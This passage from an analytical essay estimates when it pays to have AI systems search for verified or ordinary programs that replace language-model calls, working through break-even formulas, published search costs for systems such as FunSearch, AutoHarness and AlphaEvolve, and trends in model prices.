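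The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likes the idea of using AI to build verified tools but also objects that they can't replace generally capable AI, because they wouldn't be competitive with it. A verified program for adding numbers or storing passwords may be as good as anything available. But better proofs can't answer the objection, because they don't give a program the breadth of a language model.

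## What it costs to turn a capability into code

A program can be worth having even if it can do fewer things than a language model. A company that uses a large model thousands of times a day for one narrow job only needs a program that does that job. Switching to the program saves money overall if it costs less to obtain than it saves over its useful life.

That fixed cost, *F*, includes the search, scoring, specification and proof described at the start, including failed searches. It also includes formulation, which means deciding what the program should do, writing the scoring function and supplying background knowledge. Anyone satisfied with test results can skip the specification and proof, but Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal requires both.

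As before, the break-even number of uses is the fixed cost divided by the saving per use:

n = F / (M − m)

Here *M* is the cost of one use of the network and *m* is the cost of one use of the program, including any loss from worse results. The program also has to stay useful for that many uses. The StarCraft program for eight marines stopped winning when the researchers shortened the marines' range of sight. Repairing or replacing such a program incurs part of *F* again.

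Some programs never break even. The collection of written science facts described earlier gave about 28 more wrong answers per 100 questions than a very small language model. If each wrong answer costs the user 10 cents, the program's extra mistakes cost about 2.8 cents per question. Google Cloud charges $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-20b, a much larger model. At those prices, an answer that uses 200 of each costs less than a hundredth of a cent, so the program can't save enough on computing to make up for its mistakes.

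### A break-even sum for game-playing programs

AutoHarness, which wrote programs for 16 one-player text games, comes closest to supplying the figures for a real calculation. Lou and colleagues spent about $640 to have GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-High play the same games, while the programs cost almost nothing to run. GPT-5.2 played each game ten times and GPT-5.2-High five times, which makes 240 plays at an average of $2.67. GPT-5.2-High, which the programs roughly matched, reasons at greater length and probably cost more than the average. It can't have cost more than $8 per play, because at that price its 80 plays would account for the whole $640. The average of $2.67 is the more cautious choice for *M*.

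The search took 89.4 rounds per game on average, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. In its list of late August 2026, Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for this model. Suppose a round uses 20,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output. The search for one program then costs

89.4 × (0.02 × $0.30 + 0.01 × $2.50) = $2.77

To estimate the rest of the fixed cost, suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and spends eight hours on a set-up shared by all 16 games, then two hours on a specification for each game. Suppose also that each program needs ten proofs at $13.65 each, the average that *SeVerus* reports for Claude Opus 4.5 on proof tasks in existing projects. Running the programs and testing the candidates count as free, which is reasonable for simple text games.

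| What the fixed cost includes | Fixed cost per game | Plays to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls for the search | $2.77 | 2 |
| Also a share of the set-up | $52.77 | 20 |
| Also a specification | $252.77 | 95 |
| Also ten proofs | $389.27 | 146 |

The guess about tokens has little effect on the full total. If each round used ten times as many tokens, the last row would rise from 146 plays to 156. The engineer's time makes up almost two thirds of the cost, and the proofs make up most of the rest. Those proofs would cover only a modest property, such as the legality of every move.

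The number of uses a program needs to break even depends heavily on which network it replaces. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) estimates the cost of data tasks carried out by AI agents, using list prices from 6 October 2026. One task costs $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and at most about $0.055 with GLM, a cheaper model. A program with a fixed cost of $389 would break even after about 46 uses at the first price and about 7,100 at the second. If a cheap model already does the job well enough, the program has to beat that model's price, and comparing it with the most expensive model exaggerates the saving.

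### What the searches cost

The next table collects published figures on searches. Two of its sources have not yet been introduced. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that states a hypothesis and a prediction before it writes each program. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes companies and laboratories that have used Google's system.

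| System | Published | Task | Amount of search | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 2023 | One admissible set of 3,003 vectors | 2 million programs | $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing |
| ShinkaEvolve, developers' run | 2025 | Packing 26 circles | 150 generations | About $12 |
| ShinkaEvolve, later comparison | 2026 | Each of nine mathematical problems | 500 to 800 generations | $20 in model calls |
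| Independent or sequential sampling | 2026 | Each of the same nine problems | As much as the budget allowed | $20 in model calls |
| The Little Scientist | 2026 | Finding patterns in DNA | 2,100 model calls | |
| AutoHarness | 2026 | Each of 16 text games | 89 rounds on average | |
| GPT-5.2 models playing those games directly | 2026 | 240 plays | No search | About $640 in model calls |
| AlphaEvolve at Coolblue, a retailer | 2026 | Forecasting demand | 200 iterations | |
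| AlphaEvolve at Klarna, a payments company | 2026 | Training a large model | Nearly 6,000 programs | |

In the table, ShinkaEvolve used about 13,000 times fewer programs than FunSearch and cost about 70 to 120 times less, but the two systems worked on different tasks. Nobody has measured what FunSearch would cost on circle packing or what ShinkaEvolve would cost on admissible sets, so the table doesn't establish that the cost of search fell by that much.

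The units also differ between systems. A FunSearch program is one short function written by a fast model and costs less than a tenth of a cent. A ShinkaEvolve generation cost about 8 cents in its developers' run and 2.5 to 4 cents in the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, who used different models and settings. A call in The Little Scientist is a whole session in which an agent reads its notes, changes the code and runs a quick test. In a round of AutoHarness, a program plays up to ten games at once, then one step consolidates the errors and another rewrites the code.

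The figures also cover different expenses. FunSearch's figure is for cloud computing, while the $20 budgets cover model calls but not the processors that ran each candidate program for up to five minutes.

Failed runs are another reason for caution. FunSearch completed the admissible set in two of five runs. If $800 to $1,400 is the price of one run, a success cost $2,000 to $3,500 on average. ShinkaEvolve matched its developers' circle-packing result in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them. At $12 a run, that would be $12 per success with the hints and about $36 without, though three runs are very little evidence. The hints reduce the cost of search by shifting some of it to the work of formulating the problem, and nobody records that part. Peran and colleagues want researchers to publish the distribution of results over many runs instead of the best case,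 which would make this calculation possible for other systems.

Smith's results suggest that a system may make more model calls than its task needs. The Little Scientist wrote a program that finds the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. The program averaged 0.842 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and it ran 11 times as fast. Smith then compared ten versions of the system, with different parts removed, with repeated one-shot requests to the same model. Seven did no better than the one-shot requests. The full system did worse than the one-shot requests while using seven to eight times as many tokens, and the best version gave the model little more than the problem and its last attempt. This is one independent researcher's study of mainly one task, so it isn't conclusive, but it agrees with what Gideoni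 and colleagues found for ShinkaEvolve.

### Google's price for AlphaEvolve

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. It charges for the Gemini model and adds a fee of twice the model's price, so a customer pays three times as much per token as for the model alone:

| Price per million tokens | Model | AlphaEvolve fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, input | $2.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
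| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, output | $12.00 | $24.00 | $36.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, input | $1.50 | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, output | $9.00 | $18.00 | $27.00 |

If each candidate program takes 10,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, including reasoning tokens, it costs 24 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through AlphaEvolve. At that rate, Coolblue's 200 candidates would cost $48 and Klarna's 6,000 would cost $1,440. Calling the model directly from a simple sampling loop would cost $16 and $480 for the same number of tokens. Gideoni and colleagues' results suggest that such a loop might do about as well, although they couldn't run AlphaEvolve itself.

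These prices don't include scoring, because the customer's own machines test the candidates. Scoring costs very little in Google's tutorial, where an ordinary computer scores circle packings. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, however, tested its candidates on Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers. Novikov and colleagues consider 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. Scoring 1,000 such candidates would cost $5,000 at an assumed 5 cents an hour for an ordinary processor core, or $200,000 at $2 an hour for a graphics chip. The tokens for those candidates would cost $240.

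The customer also has to supply the starting program and the scoring function. *Google Cloud's Quantify the optimization target*, part of the service's documentation, tells users to turn whatever they care about into a single number that rises as solutions get better. For speed, the score can simply be minus the running time. Coolblue's score took more thought. It combines the accuracy of forecasts for the next 7 days and the next 28 with a heavy penalty for predicting too little demand. To include that penalty, someone had to know before the search began that the company wants to avoid running out of stock.

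InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, calls this design "real work" and attributes almost all the impressive results from such systems to well-designed environments. The mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems spent, on average, at most a few hours setting up each one. At $100 an hour, three hours of setup would cost $300, or 15 times the $20 that Gideoni and colleagues allowed for a search.

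### How fast model prices are falling

Researchers disagree about how fast model prices are falling, partly because they measure different things. Suppose last year's best model scored 60% on a test that cost $10 to run. This year a small model also scores 60% and costs $1.50, while the new best model scores 75% and costs $40. The price of a 60% score has fallen by a factor of almost seven, but the price of running the test on the best model has quadrupled.

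Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found both trends in real data from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on the market, then followed the models that offered the best score for their price. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, and it fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On a test of difficult science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest group of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because they got bigger and reasoned at greater length.

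Better algorithms lower prices by an estimated factor of about 3 per year, not counting the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Competition can't keep reducing prices at the same rate, because sellers eventually run out of profit margin to give up.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks and calculated how the price per token changed for models of equal capability. This price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of roughly 10% to 59%. It fell because new models were more capable at similar prices, while the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, and the price for equal capability did not fall from January to July 2026.

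A buyer cares more about the price of a completed task than the price of a token. After allowing for capability, Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell. But the token counts for this part of the study come from one measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman, by contrast, estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen by a factor of about 13 per year since 2023. Zhu's token counts cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, and Zhu accepts that the data can't be used to test it.

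The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is probably closer to the relevant price for program search than Zhu's index, which covers the whole market, because a buyer can choose the cheapest model that is good enough. After two years, a search that costs $20 today would cost between $0.20 and $0.80 at their rates and about $7 at Zhu's.

Both figures assume that the buyer switches to whichever model offers the best value. A buyer who stays with one company's models can end up paying more per token instead. AlphaEvolve originally used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write most of its candidate programs, and Google still lists that model at $0.60 per million output tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs $9, or 15 times as much, and $27 with the AlphaEvolve fee. The search is cheaper with the newer model only if it finds a good program using far fewer tokens.

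Coding agents make the price of a task harder to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that their token use varies greatly between problems, and even between runs on the same problem. Agents repeatedly feed the same material into the model, which raises the cost. Runs that used more tokens did not succeed more often.

### When cheaper models make code less attractive

Cheaper models reduce the cost of finding a program, but they also reduce the cost of using a network instead. Let *H* be the part of the fixed cost that pays for people, and *S* the part that pays for model calls. Suppose all model prices fall by a factor of *k* and the program costs nothing to run. The break-even number of uses becomes

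n = (H + S/k) / (M/k) = (kH + S) / M

which rises with *k*. In the example of the text games, *H* is $250 and *S* is about $139. A tenfold fall in model prices would cut the fixed cost from $389 to $264. But each play by the network would then cost 27 cents, so the program would need about 990 plays to break even instead of 146.

Falling prices therefore help people who want a program for reasons other than saving money, such as having a proof. Lower prices weaken the purely financial case for producing one unless the human part of the cost falls at least as fast as the price of using the network.

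The costs and savings are different for a program that has to match the best available network. If the leading models keep getting more expensive to run, each use of the program saves more. But the program then has to match each new leading model, and one that matched GPT-5.2 may perform worse than GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether the fixed cost will keep falling

There are good reasons to expect costs to keep falling for tasks like those in the table of searches, despite the table's problems. Even by Zhu's cautious estimate, the price of equal capability fell over the whole period. Simple sampling, which costs almost nothing to set up, does about as well as elaborate systems on the tasks where researchers have compared them. Stronger models may also need fewer attempts, which could partly explain why AlphaEvolve samples far fewer programs than FunSearch did.

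Peran and colleagues also point out that a reusable program, once a model has written it, can solve a whole family of problems without further model calls. They suggest that even much more capable models might still write such tools rather than reason through every problem afresh, which would be wasteful.

Better coding agents could reduce the human part of the cost as well. Google already provides an add-on that lets coding agents run AlphaEvolve. If an agent could also interview the users and write a trustworthy scoring function, *H* might fall from hundreds of dollars to a few. That would save more than any plausible fall in token prices. If *H* is $300 and a search costs $20, making the search ten times cheaper reduces the total by less than 6%, while halving *H* reduces it by 47%.

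So far, the evidence that agents can do this is weak. They write scoring code easily, but the earlier examples of loopholes and misstated problems show that the code may measure the wrong thing, and a person who understands the task still has to check it. In Google's announcement, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says that AlphaEvolve narrows the search, while JetBrains engineers remain responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

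The published record also makes searches look cheaper than they are. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote only satisfied customers, and they don't say what any of the searches cost or how many other projects failed. If only one project in five succeeds, the average cost per success is five times the average cost per project. Failed projects may also use more human time than successful ones, since people keep changing the set-up in the hope of a better result.

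Most of these projects never produce proofs, which would add to their cost. The average of $13.65 per proof covers only gaps in projects that people had mostly finished, so a proof from scratch would probably cost more. A program that needs frequent updates may also need new proofs repeatedly. Proofs will probably get cheaper as models improve, but deciding what to prove depends on human work, and that cost may fall more slowly.

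### Cheaper programs and a wider range of programs

All of these figures come from tasks where a search found something useful. They say little about what it would cost to write a program for a task where nobody has succeeded. Let *c* be the cost of one run and *p* the chance that it finds a competitive program. The average cost of a success is then

c / p

Cheaper models reduce *c*. If *p* is 1 in 35, as it was for FunSearch's cap set of 512 points, a tenfold fall in *c* makes a success ten times cheaper. But no amount of spending will produce a success if *p* is zero, either because the search space contains no competitive program or because no score could be used to recognise one.

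Between these cases are tasks where success is very unlikely but possible. Cheaper search does make more of these tasks feasible. Suppose one run in 1,000 succeeds. With a budget for ten runs, the chance of at least one success is about 1%. If runs become ten times cheaper, the same budget gives about a 10% chance, and if they become a hundred times cheaper, about 63%. This works only if scoring costs fall too and the score can distinguish a successful program from the failures.

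A wider range may depend more on raising *p*, through better models or a better formulation of the problem. Smith concludes that language-model agents select and recombine what the model learned in training, and don't reason beyond it. If so, longer searches with the same model will soon stop helping, and new kinds of program will require new models or people who formulate the problem differently. Gideoni and colleagues' largest gain, on the uncertainty inequality, came from people reformulating the problem.

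The range of capabilities that can be turned into code has clearly grown. FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines in 2023, and by 2026 coding agents were writing whole programs that beat trained networks in StarCraft battles. But most of the successes, including this one, have been on tasks with built-in scores and a few meaningful quantities to reason about. No search has yet produced a competitive program for recognising varied photographs or holding an open conversation, so there is no success from which to estimate *p* for those tasks, even if the price of finding sorting routines or packing rules falls.

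Researchers could measure the range directly by fixing a list of tasks that only networks now do well, giving each year's best agents the same budget and human help, and publishing every attempt with its full cost. They would also have to compare the resulting programs with that year's best networks, since a program that matches an old network may no longer be competitive.
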